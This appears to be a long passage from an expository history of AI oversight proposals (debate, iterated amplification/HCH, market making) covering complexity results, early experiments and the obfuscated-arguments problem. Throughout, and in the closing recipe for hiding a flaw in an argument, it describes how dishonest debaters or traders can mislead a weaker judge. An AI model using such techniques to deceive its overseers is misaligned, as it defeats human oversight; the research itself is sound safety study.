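Debate can also settle what an algorithm with little memory will output, even if it runs for 2^100 steps. A defender who claims that the algorithm ends with "yes" states what its memory will hold halfway through. The opponent then picks the half in which the defender's claims don't fit together. The defender states what the memory will hold at the midpoint of that half, and the two repeat the process. After 100 rounds only one step remains in dispute, and it is easy to check.

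Other researchers replaced the two kinds of step with actual players. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied two provers with unlimited computing power and opposite interests who argue before a weak referee. The referee runs in polynomial time but can toss coins and question each prover in private. Feige and Kilian showed that the referee can settle any problem in PSPACE by asking each prover one question and getting one answer. With many rounds, the referee can settle any problem that an ordinary algorithm can solve in exponential time, a class that probably includes many more problems.

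### The theorem of 2018

Irving and colleagues turned this structure into a way of training AI systems. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. A debater needs to refute only one of the other's points to win, whereas in competitive debating an unanswered argument counts against a team. A debater who abandons one line of argument for another loses. These rules keep debates short, because each debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments.

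For its theoretical analysis, "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with H, a polynomial-time algorithm that answers "true" or "false". Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". Which problems H can settle depends on how much of the debate it receives before answering.

| Statements before the verdict | The answer to q is "yes" if | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One, from Alice | there is an x such that H(q, x) | NP |
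| Two | there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Polynomially many | there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ ... H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, ...) | PSPACE |

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes between P and PSPACE, with one more alternation at each level. The last row of the table is the theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect players reach the right answer. The proof takes two lines because, by a textbook result, every PSPACE problem has the form in the table.

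Counting primes shows how a debate can settle a question that the judge could not work out alone. The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks a half to dispute. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
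|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to saying that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but whenever a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too. If she had said six and divided it correctly, Bob could not have won any dispute. For primes below 2^100, the debate takes 100 rounds instead of four. The judge does some addition along the way and tests a single number at the end.

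Bob's task is much harder than the judge's, because he needs to know which half is wrong. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below 2^100 takes at least about 2^50 steps, or a million billion. The theorem avoids this difficulty because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

For this reason the theorem doesn't prove the proposal's central conjecture, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The theorem assumes perfect players, and a liar loses because the other side has a winning strategy. The conjecture is about debaters with limited abilities, for whom finding a refutation could be harder than inventing the lie.

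The theorem also assumes that the debate uses a judge H suited to the problem. Such an H exists for each problem in PSPACE, but a developer has to work with the people or models available.

### When the value of the game is the truth

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value. In a debate, this is the chance of winning that one side can guarantee itself however well the other side plays. The value exists even if the judge sometimes decides at random or the players move at the same time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debate as a zero-sum game in which the first player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts. If a suitable protocol exists for a question, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff.

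The game has a value for every judge, so the existence of a value doesn't show that the winning answer is true. Suppose that somebody judges the game of doors and keys from a distance and wrongly believes that the iron key doesn't fit the cellar. The judge is right about the other eight of the nine pairs of door and key, but the opponent chooses the cellar every time and wins. The value of the game is now "false", although every door has its key. Good players look for the cases the judge gets wrong, so a systematic error, which repeats in the same direction, can do damage far out of proportion to its frequency.

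Debate also relies on concessions, as Lorenzen's dialogues do. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters agree on three statements and disagree about whether a fourth follows. A judge who understands none of the technical terms can still see that it follows and name the winner. The judge doesn't have to check the three statements, but the verdict then depends on a debater having a reason to object if one of them is false, and neither will object if both have made the same mistake.

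Some truths don't fit into a tree of this kind. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that any two-player zero-sum game can serve as a debate about who wins it, but that few problems come in that form. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that nobody ever reveals. Two debaters can argue about whether the coin landed heads, but their argument never reaches a point that settles the question.

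The halving method works for a process that follows fixed rules, because a wrong result must come from a wrong step, but it can fail when the process involves chance. Suppose the question is what typically happens in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and Alice describes 100 heads in a row. Bob can't point to a wrong step, because any single toss may come up heads. He could point to the total instead, since 100 fair tosses all come up heads only about once in 10^30 attempts. But in 2018 Irving and colleagues doubted that every misleading sample has such a telltale feature, and they left open how to debate random processes in a natural way.

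A question may also need a longer debate than the rules allow. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater should be able to win by showing this. Asked who wins a certain game, Alice could say she doesn't know because the game will go on too long to settle in 100 moves. She then plays to delay the end, while Bob plays to win quickly. If he wins within 100 moves, he refutes her claim. Otherwise, it stands. The judge must reward an admission of ignorance only if the debater defends it successfully, or debaters could use one to escape every hard question.

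The remaining condition is that the players play well. A debate is a single play of the game, and a player can win one play with a false claim, just as the defender with a missing key can win if the opponent picks the wrong door. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play Go. The amateur can count the final score and reasonably conclude that the winner is stronger, even without understanding the moves. The result is good evidence only if both players are strong and fairly evenly matched. Even that may not be enough, because in an obfuscated argument both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

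### An experiment with handwritten digits

In 2018 AI systems couldn't hold a useful debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested a game without words. The experiment, now mainly of historical interest, used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed.

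They first trained the judge to recognise digits from pixels chosen at random from the strokes. It named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time from six pixels and 48.2 percent from four. Then one debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, taking turns to reveal a pixel. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, but each could choose the pixels that most helped its case. Both used a search program rather than a trained model. Before each move, the program tried out 10,000 continuations and could consult the judge about each, so the experiment came close to testing perfect play.

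In the main version, the liar had to commit to a digit at the start. Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if any lie succeeded. In a version harder for the honest player, the liar named no digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
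|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Honest debaters did much better when the liar had to commit to one lie. A liar who can change the story can answer every reply with a different lie, and a short debate has too few turns to rebut them all. Moving second also helped the honest debater. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest debater won on 90.4 percent of images when moving second and 87.4 percent when moving first.

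The last column isn't quite comparable with the judge working alone, because a judge who hears two named digits chooses between those two, while the judge working alone chose among ten. But the liar also got nine attempts at each image. In the middle column the judge still chooses among ten, and the gain is smaller but still clear, at 11 to 15 percentage points.

Most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, and it was especially easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that debaters could reveal only pixels from the strokes. A blank spot where an 8 has ink would prove that a digit is not an 8, but the rules didn't allow debaters to reveal one. The debaters knew the right answer and played nearly perfectly, but for some images no sequence of moves would prove that answer.

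They also built a website where people could play a version with photographs. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog and argue in ordinary language about which it is, and each may show the judge one pixel. That pixel can settle more than it seems to, because if Alice says a spot is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he leaves it hidden, he concedes the point. Irving and colleagues found in informal games that lying was extremely difficult, but they reported no formal results.

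### How much of a debate the judge has to read

In the 2018 theorem, the judge may need a polynomial amount of time, which can still be far more than a person has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate a judge can read and still decide correctly. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict against any opponent. The count includes bits of the question as well as bits of the debate, and the judge can choose each bit based on the earlier ones.

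They prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an added advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the question.

The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, the judge's reasoning can be written as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. After the debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate, ending with the verdict. If she has cheated, at least one output doesn't follow from its gate's inputs, and Bob names that gate. The judge then reads only the gate's number, its output and its two inputs. With 1,024 gates, the number takes 10 bits, so the judge reads 13 bits in all. With m gates, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits.

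In the other direction, reading few bits limits how complicated the judge's procedure can be. Each bit has two possible values, which can lead the judge to look in different places next, so a judge who reads k bits in any one debate looks at fewer than 2^k places across all possible debates. If k is proportional to log n, then 2^k is only polynomial in n. The debaters can leave out the rounds that the judge would never look at, and a table of polynomial length, which serves as the advice, can list everything the judge might do.

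The same count gives a minimum number of queries. If the answer can depend on any of the question's n bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes at least about log₂ n queries. A judge who tosses coins and accepts a one-in-three chance of error still needs at least log₂ n − 3.

For a question of a million bits, cross-examination takes at least 20 queries, and the number grows with the work the judge would otherwise have done. If the judge's circuit has a trillion gates, the square of the question's length, the number is 43, which is still remarkably few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the minimum, around 20, as the figure however complex the problem.

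The judge reads less, but the debaters have to do more work. Alice has to write out every gate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues set no limit on the debate's length or the debaters' computing power. Bob can find a faulty gate fairly easily by checking them one by one, but playing the original debate perfectly may still be impossible for any real system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether the result holds with limited debaters and whether debates between actual language models need so few queries.

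A query to a human judge also differs from a query about a circuit. To check whether a gate's output follows from its inputs, the judge only has to look at three bits. In a debate about two designs for a transit system, the judge might have to decide at the end whether a shorter walk to the station is worth a higher fare. That could also count as one query, however hard it is to answer well.

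## Amplification and its fixed points, 2014 to 2026

Iterated amplification has no opponent looking for the weak point in an answer, as debate does, so the result depends on how well a person splits up a question and combines the subanswers. The idea grew out of Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, in which an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action and chooses the one with the highest estimate. This works best if Hugh is very smart. In December 2014 Christiano suggested that Hugh could consult Arthur before giving a rating. With Arthur's help, Hugh can oversee an agent slightly smarter than himself, which then helps him oversee a smarter one, and so on.

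In January 2016 Christiano restated the idea in terms of questions. Suppose Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. This is HCH, and Christiano thought it the best way so far to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, although he saw plenty of problems with it. HCH is an ideal that nobody can carry out, like Peirce's completed inquiry, but it multiplies one person's thinking, whereas Peirce's inquirers keep making new observations.

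As an equation, each round of training aims at

Mₙ₊₁ = Amp(Mₙ),

where Mₙ is the model after n rounds and Amp(Mₙ) is the person with that model's help. At HCH, the intended fixed point, M = Amp(M). Real training only approximates this. Christiano warned that a person who consults an imperfect predictor is a very different thing from a good prediction of HCH, and will generally do worse. But it is the version that developers can build.

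### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles whose answers a computer can check, and replaced the person with a short program that splits up questions. In one puzzle, each of 64 items points to an item, and no two point to the same one. The task is to find which item you reach after following, say, 50 pointers from a given item. The program can look up only one pointer at a time, so it splits the 50 steps into two sets of 25, then splits each 25 into two sets of 12 and a single step. The other four puzzles were to evaluate a variable defined through other variables, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the length of the shortest path through a network, and find the label of the group a point belongs to.

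Four processes ran at the same time. The first recorded how the program split up sample questions with the model's help. The second trained another network to imitate the program, which stood in for a person whose time would be expensive. The third used this imitator and the model together to answer questions, and the fourth trained the model on those answers. The puzzles started with 8 items and grew, to a maximum of 64, whenever the model could predict at least 85 percent of its training answers.

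The model learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, and needed about twice as much computation per question. But its training used the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The model first learned to follow chains of two or three pointers, which the program could follow without help, and then used these to learn longer chains.

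These experiments, now mainly of historical interest, showed that the loop could reach the right fixed point when the splitting was flawless and every direct lookup returned the truth. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world questions. Some later work has examined parts of the scheme separately, including trials in which people judged small steps of an argument and no models were trained. One researcher planned to add overseer mistakes to the 2018 system and measure whether each round increased or reduced them, but left the field before finishing.

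### One fixed point, many or none

Suppose every question has a level. People answer questions at level 0 without help, and for any other question they consult the model only about questions at lower levels. Suppose also that they always respond in the same way to the same subanswers. Then there is exactly one fixed point, by induction from the leaves:

1. At level 0, the person's answer doesn't depend on the model, so every fixed point contains the same answers.
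2. If all fixed points agree on every level below n, a person facing a question at level n receives the same subanswers in each of them, and so gives the same answer.
3. All fixed points therefore agree at every level.

The same reasoning shows that the loop reaches its fixed point. With perfect training, the first round settles the answers at level 0 regardless of the model's earlier answers, the second settles those at level 1, and so on. The final answers can still be false. If the person believes that 15 is prime, the loop will settle on that and on a wrong count of primes.

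Without levels, the argument fails. If a person passes every question to the model unchanged and copies the reply, then Amp(M) = M for every model, so every possible set of answers is a fixed point and training leaves the model where it started. If the person instead passes on a yes-or-no question and gives the opposite of the reply, no definite answer is a fixed point, and the model switches between "yes" and "no" forever. A model that randomly says "yes" half the time is a fixed point, however. In general, if there are finitely many questions and answers and the person makes a limited number of calls, the person's answer probabilities vary continuously with the model's. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one fixed point when answers can be random, but there may be more than one.

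False answers can also support each other. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives an example in a discussion of *AI safety via market making* (2020), a related proposal by Evan Hubinger. The claim that 8 − 5 = 2 can be justified by the claim that 2 + 5 = 8, which can itself be justified by 8 − 5 = 2. Each claim follows from the other, so a person who checks only the steps between them will accept both. Hubinger agrees that HCH can have several fixed points if questions don't get smaller, and that whatever selects among them could have "quite a lot of power over the final result".

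Limiting the tree's depth restores uniqueness but may not help otherwise. In another example from that discussion, a person who is asked for 100 + 100 asks a copy for 2 × 100, who asks another copy for 100 + 100, and so on. The last copy has nobody left to ask and guesses 150, so the final answer is 150 however long the chain is, because nobody makes the question easier.

Circular questions can be harmless, as one in the 2018 shortest-path puzzle shows. To find the first step of a route, the program asks the model that same question. Half the time it also draws a random neighbouring point, and it keeps whichever suggestion is closer to the destination. To find a distance, it adds 1 to the distance from the next point. This rule prevents a ring of points from having false distances that are all consistent, because each point would have to be one step farther from the destination than the next,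 all the way round.

### How errors grow

The induction assumes perfect training and people who never slip. Suppose instead that a person combining subanswers goes wrong 1 percent of the time, that each question needs three subanswers, and that one wrong subanswer spoils the result. If the subanswers have an error rate of e, the rate one level up is at most

0.01 + 3e.

If the answers to leaf questions have a 1 percent error rate, the rate can grow to 4 percent one level up, then 13, then 40. The tree that reaches 40 percent has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 people, each with a 1 percent chance of a mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the exact chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33 percent. With one more level, the tree has 121 people and the chance rises to 70 percent.

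Christiano recognized this problem in 2016 and proposed consulting several copies of the model and having them vote. Suppose that a question depends on one subanswer, and the person takes the majority of three independent attempts at it. The majority is wrong if exactly two attempts are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three are, which has probability e³. Adding the person's own 1 percent gives a new error rate of about

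0.01 + 3e² − 2e³.

| Level | Starting from 10% error | Starting from 55% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 55% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 58.5% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 91.1% |

An error rate that starts below about 48 percent falls to about 1 percent and stays there, while one that starts above 48 percent climbs towards 100 percent. If a question needs three different subanswers and three copies vote on each, the person makes nine calls and the threshold drops to about 11 percent.

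Voting helps only if the copies make different mistakes. Copies of one model have learned from the same data and may all misread a question the same way. If they are always right or wrong together, the majority is wrong as often as a single copy, and the error rates for a question with three subanswers are again 1, 4, 13 and 40 percent. Voting also needs answers that can be matched or compared. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If copies with different good answers can't recognize one another's answers as good, voting can't reduce the error rate below 1 percent.

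Voting can make very long tasks feasible when mistakes are independent. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, an online note, reports that a language-model system called MAKER completed a million steps without an error by voting among independent samples. The note describes independence as the main constraint when language models do the checking.

People can also catch mistakes as they read the subanswers. If they catch a share c of the wrong ones, each level multiplies the inherited error by 3(1 − c) instead of 3, so errors stay bounded only if people catch more than two in three. If they catch 80 percent, the error rate settles at about 2.5 percent. But this assumes that wrong answers are equally easy to catch at every level. Because all the readers in the tree reason alike, a mistake that persuades one will persuade the others. In the extreme case,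 an answer could persuade whoever reads it to repeat it in response to every question. Giving that answer to every question would then be another fixed point.

Hubinger hopes to avoid this because HCH consists entirely of people, and the developer can control what they do. The power of the tree should then come from their reasoning and not from "memetic selection", the spread of ideas that people are likely to repeat. People could, for example, refuse to read long or unusual answers. Christiano noted in 2016 that the more guarded the person is, the less the system can do.

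Training could add a further distortion. A model that only matches the person's answers has no incentive to influence the person. But Hubinger points out that a model that optimizes for its later accuracy might give simpler, less useful subanswers, because they make the person reading them easier to predict.

### Can people split up hard questions?

Ought, a research organization, ran trials of what it called factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small pieces and working on each separately. The trials involved no machine learning, according to Evans, one of the researchers. They were meant to test whether amplification, debate and similar methods could work.

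In the trial Ought (2020) reported, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they thought at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each participant saw one step of the case and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence shown. Ought collected 2,722 of these estimates. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

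| What participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims, and subclaims with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Splitting the work let people who had never read the review reject most false claims, though they also rejected most true ones. The figures probably overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the cut-offs for each row after seeing the results. With a different cut-off, accuracy in the last row fell to 55 percent. Ought also could not tell whether adding subclaims had helped.

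Participants tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50 percent even when the claim was false. Averaging doesn't remove this error, because the participants shared it. Ought got its best results by relying on the most sceptical participants.

Other mistakes came from splitting the text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations described them as "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, since one had graduated from college. But the clues were scattered over about 5,000 characters, and the critic could quote only about 200 in a rebuttal. In another case the flaw was a missing piece of evidence, which no quotation could show. Ought suggested allowing rebuttals in the critic's own words and building larger trees.

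The trial was also easier than amplification in one respect, because experts who had read the whole review built the trees. Shah distinguishes two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis. In the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a tree of subquestions that a person could check step by step. In the strong version, the person can also find the right subquestions. Shah argues that debate needs only the weak version, because skilled debaters can find the tree, while amplification and HCH need the strong one. Ought's trees tested something closer to the weak version, using arguments with only a few steps.

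Christiano and colleagues respond to such doubts by arguing that splitting a question doesn't have to be efficient, since even a slight gain over a single copy of the model is enough. Copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the rivalries of a human workplace. But the improvement has to continue at every stage. If the person and the copies can do no better than one copy, the model is already at a fixed point, however far it is from the best possible answers. Hubinger suggests that a tree of people might be unable to reproduce flashes of insight.

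Opinions vary widely about what such trees could achieve. In an early discussion of HCH, one participant guessed that ten levels of people, each thinking for a day and asking ten questions, could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Another participant replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. The person at the top would have to recognize a good theory of gravity after studying the mathematics for one day.

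### Market making

In Hubinger's market making, one person hears all the arguments, so nobody has to split up the question. The method trains two models, a market maker and a trader. The market maker predicts how probable the person will finally think a statement is. The trader writes an argument to move this prediction as far as possible in either direction. The market maker sees the argument and predicts again, and the two continue until the prediction stops changing. The person then gives a final probability based on all the arguments. Training rewards the market maker for how close each prediction was to that probability, and the trader for how far each argument moved the prediction. After training, the developer keeps only the market maker.

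Suppose the statement is that a certain bridge is safe, and the market maker starts at 70 percent. The trader produces an inspection report describing cracks, and the prediction falls to 20 percent. The trader then shows that engineers have since repaired the cracks, and the prediction rises to 90 percent. If no further argument would change the prediction, a well-trained market maker should start at 90 percent, without seeing either argument.

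Market making ends at a belief that no further argument would change, which resembles Wright's superassertibility. HCH ends with what a person says after consulting copies of themselves about subquestions, and nobody in the tree has to look for the most convincing objection. Hubinger thinks market making ends closer to a person's considered view than debate does, because debate brings out only the best arguments for two positions, while a trader may use any argument for any position. But he accepts that false arguments might still convince the person more than true ones. Shah similarly points out that a person who no longer changes their mind isn't necessarily right.

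The trader must also optimize only for its next move. Otherwise it could earn more by releasing information in small pieces, or by moving the prediction from 20 to 80 percent and back as often as possible. Hubinger therefore wants the developer to check both models for planning beyond the current step.

Even then, the process may not settle on the truth. Shah imagines many coin flips that the models can see but the person can inspect only one at a time. The person estimates the number of heads as the heads seen so far plus half the unseen flips. If the market maker announces the true number at once and never moves, the trader earns nothing. A trader that reveals one random coin at a time moves the person's estimate by half a head each time, and earns a reward whenever the market maker follows. Shah therefore expects that training wouldn't lead the market maker to give the true number immediately.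 Hubinger replies that a trader that takes the market maker's behaviour as given wouldn't choose its strategy for that reason, but he concedes that nobody knows whether his methods would produce such a trader.

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts market making to groups of language models, which trade by adding evidence or steps of reasoning. The price in this market reflects the models' collective belief, whereas Hubinger's market maker predicts a person's belief.

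### How hard a question can each method settle?

Shah also objected that market making is much weaker than debate. If the question is the sum of a million numbers, and the person can add only two at a time, a debate settles it in about 20 rounds by halving the list each round, as with the count of primes. In market making, the person has no reason to believe a claim about the sum of half the list, so the trader would need about a million small arguments.

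Hubinger answered that the trader could cite the market maker's own predictions for the two halves, so the person would only have to add them. Induction on the length of the list then shows that if no trader can move the market maker's predictions, they must be right. Shah accepted this for sums. But the induction works because each half is a smaller problem, which is not the case with 8 − 5 and 2 + 5.

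Hubinger used similar inductions in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) and *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) to work out which problems each method could solve if its models were perfect and the person were a polynomial-time algorithm. Three of the resulting classes, EXP, NEXP and R, are at least as large as PSPACE. EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, and NEXP contains those whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. R contains every problem that some program is guaranteed to answer eventually.

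| Method | Where it is meant to end | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The answer a debater can defend against any reply | PSPACE |
| Ordinary HCH | What the person says after consulting copies | EXP |
| Market making | The belief no further argument would move | EXP |
| Debate in which a debater can question earlier copies of the opponent | As for debate | NEXP |
| HCH or market making with pointers | As above, but people can refer to texts of any length | R |

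These are minimum powers, and the methods might reach further. The proof for HCH considers a computation of, for example, 2^100 steps. A person asked about the computer's state at one step asks copies of themselves about the previous step, then applies a single rule. The questions stay short because a step's number has only about a hundred binary digits. By induction, only the true history of the computation is consistent. Pointers also let people handle a memory too large to write out, so the same strategy works for any program that eventually stops.

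In this proof, each answer depends on the one before it. If each round of training settles one more step, the loop needs about 10^30 rounds, and a single uncorrected mistake can change every later answer. One critic objected that no physical machine is likely to solve problems outside P, so safety arguments about these end points don't apply to any system people could build. The reply was that trained models will fall short, but that it is still useful to know where perfect training would lead.

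Irving doubts the strongest result, because he thinks R is unlikely to be the right class for market making once the theory includes further obstacles, though he has no formal model of them. The proof leaves out practical limits such as how much data people can supply. He still finds the comparison of classes useful because people are unreliable, and a method that reaches a higher class should, other things being equal, help them notice more problems.

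### Doing without HCH

Some researchers trust debate because it might give the same answers as HCH. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, is unsure that HCH should be the standard. Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) tries to justify debate without relying on a tree of subquestions. The paper assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation that would make a person see what is wrong with it. A dishonest defeater is itself a bad argument, so it has a defeater too.

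In Demski's version of debate, a debater gains 1 point for an apparently decisive reply, and the opponent defeated by that reply loses 2. Either side can concede at any time. A debater who is sure a lie will score should tell it only if the chance of a successful answer is below one half. If the penalty were 1 point, lying would always be worth trying, because the debate might end before the answer came. If both debaters are honest, neither gains by changing strategy, so honesty is an equilibrium.

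Honesty may not be the only equilibrium. Honest arguments might also have replies that wrongly convince the human judge. A debater who expects such a reply does better to concede, even when the opponent has just lied. Shah argues that if every argument has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski agrees, but hopes that debaters will find honest replies more easily during training.

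Demski has also compared HCH with logical induction. In HCH, every copy is the same person at the same moment, so the person can think about a question at enormous length but can't learn a better way to split questions up. A logical inductor gives more weight to strategies that have done well. It also provably treats its future beliefs as more reliable than its present ones, while HCH has no comparable guarantee.

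One reply to Demski was that learning by trial and error has its own dangers. It works eventually, but it favours whatever passes the test, which may not be what the person wants. A strategy with its own aims could also do harm a limited number of times before it lost its influence. Deliberation in HCH starts from the person's own values, and a careful enough person might keep such strategies out, although nobody knows whether this would work. Demski answered that deliberation and trial and error can't be separated so neatly, because people who deliberate also try out ideas and drop the ones that fail.

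## Flaws that nobody can find: obfuscated arguments and the protocols against them, 2019 to 2026

The 2018 theorem is about debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step in a wrong argument. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people, who often can't find it. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the trials. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued about it before a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

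The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. It set this standard because a small statistical gain over unaided judges wouldn't show that honesty had a systematic advantage. Early debates didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on each.

### Evasion and ambiguity

Dishonest debaters often got away with changing the subject. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same even if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The other side pretended not to understand and asked its own question. The team therefore structured the debates. Each debater makes a few short claims and objects to the opponent's, and the next round is about one disputed objection. This continues until only a narrow claim is left, and the judge's opinion of that claim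 decides the debate.

With this structure, ambiguity became the main problem. A dishonest debater argued that when air trapped in an iceberg escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because the ice sinks lower. But the water spills over only if the total displacement of ice and trapped air increases, and it doesn't. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning helped defend the point being challenged, and the honest debater had trouble explaining the switch in 250 characters.

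The team's solution was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent as it was when it made a particular statement. The copy has no access to later rounds, so it can't fit its answer to the attack that followed. Suppose the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy answers no, the increase in displacement doesn't make the water spill over. If it answers yes, there is no increase. If several copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the rules for people let a debater who gets an unexpected answer return to the earlier round and replay the debate from there.

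Cross-examination doesn't help if the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either. Beth Barnes, one of the researchers, ran into this problem while playing both sides in a debate about two pipes that squirt water. Without friction, the water had to go equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step.

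### A factor that nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* named this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that an obfuscated argument's conclusion is wrong, but only a few of its many steps are false and neither debater knows which. The standard example is about prime numbers.

A computer can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. If p is an odd prime, then 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 15, 2^14 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. So 15 isn't prime, although the calculation doesn't identify 3 or 5 as factors. Some composite numbers pass this test, but a refinement called the Miller–Rabin test detects them too, and it is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to find the factors, and the security of RSA, a widely used encryption system,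 depends on this.

Suppose x is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Exactly one of the two primes is below √x, so she divides the numbers from 2 to √x into two intervals and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob has to dispute one of the intervals. He knows from a primality test that one of the claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor x, so he guesses. Alice then divides his interval in two and again claims that neither part contains a factor. If she always picks a dividing point that makes both sides equally likely to contain the factor, Bob's interval still contains it after 20 rounds in only about one in a million debates. In the other debates, all of Alice's remaining claims are true, and she wins.

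An inquirer with unlimited time could find a factor of x by trying every smaller number. Obfuscated arguments are therefore an obstacle for debaters with limited time, but not for ideal inquiry.

Honest arguments can also be long and impossible for anyone to check, so a judge who distrusted all such arguments would reject some honest ones. Suppose Bob answers Alice by proving that the test is reliable. She can reply that she is sure one step of his proof is wrong but doesn't know which. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says a flaw is very unlikely and another who says there must be one somewhere. Checking a step will rarely help the judge tell the two cases apart, because almost all the steps in the dishonest argument are correct too.

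Barnes and Christiano admit that this example wouldn't defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in such a proof is much easier than factoring x, so that Alice's failure to find one counts against her. In physics they saw no such difference. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and the only way to find the flaw was to go through every claim. The honest arguments were long too. One already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The widest disagreement about any of its smallest claims was between near certainty and 96 percent confidence. Judges often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater.

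### How to hide a flaw

A debater can construct an obfuscated argument for almost any false claim. The debater picks a related statement with about an even chance of being true, asserts it, and asserts that it supports the false claim. The debater then defends both assertions by repeating these steps.

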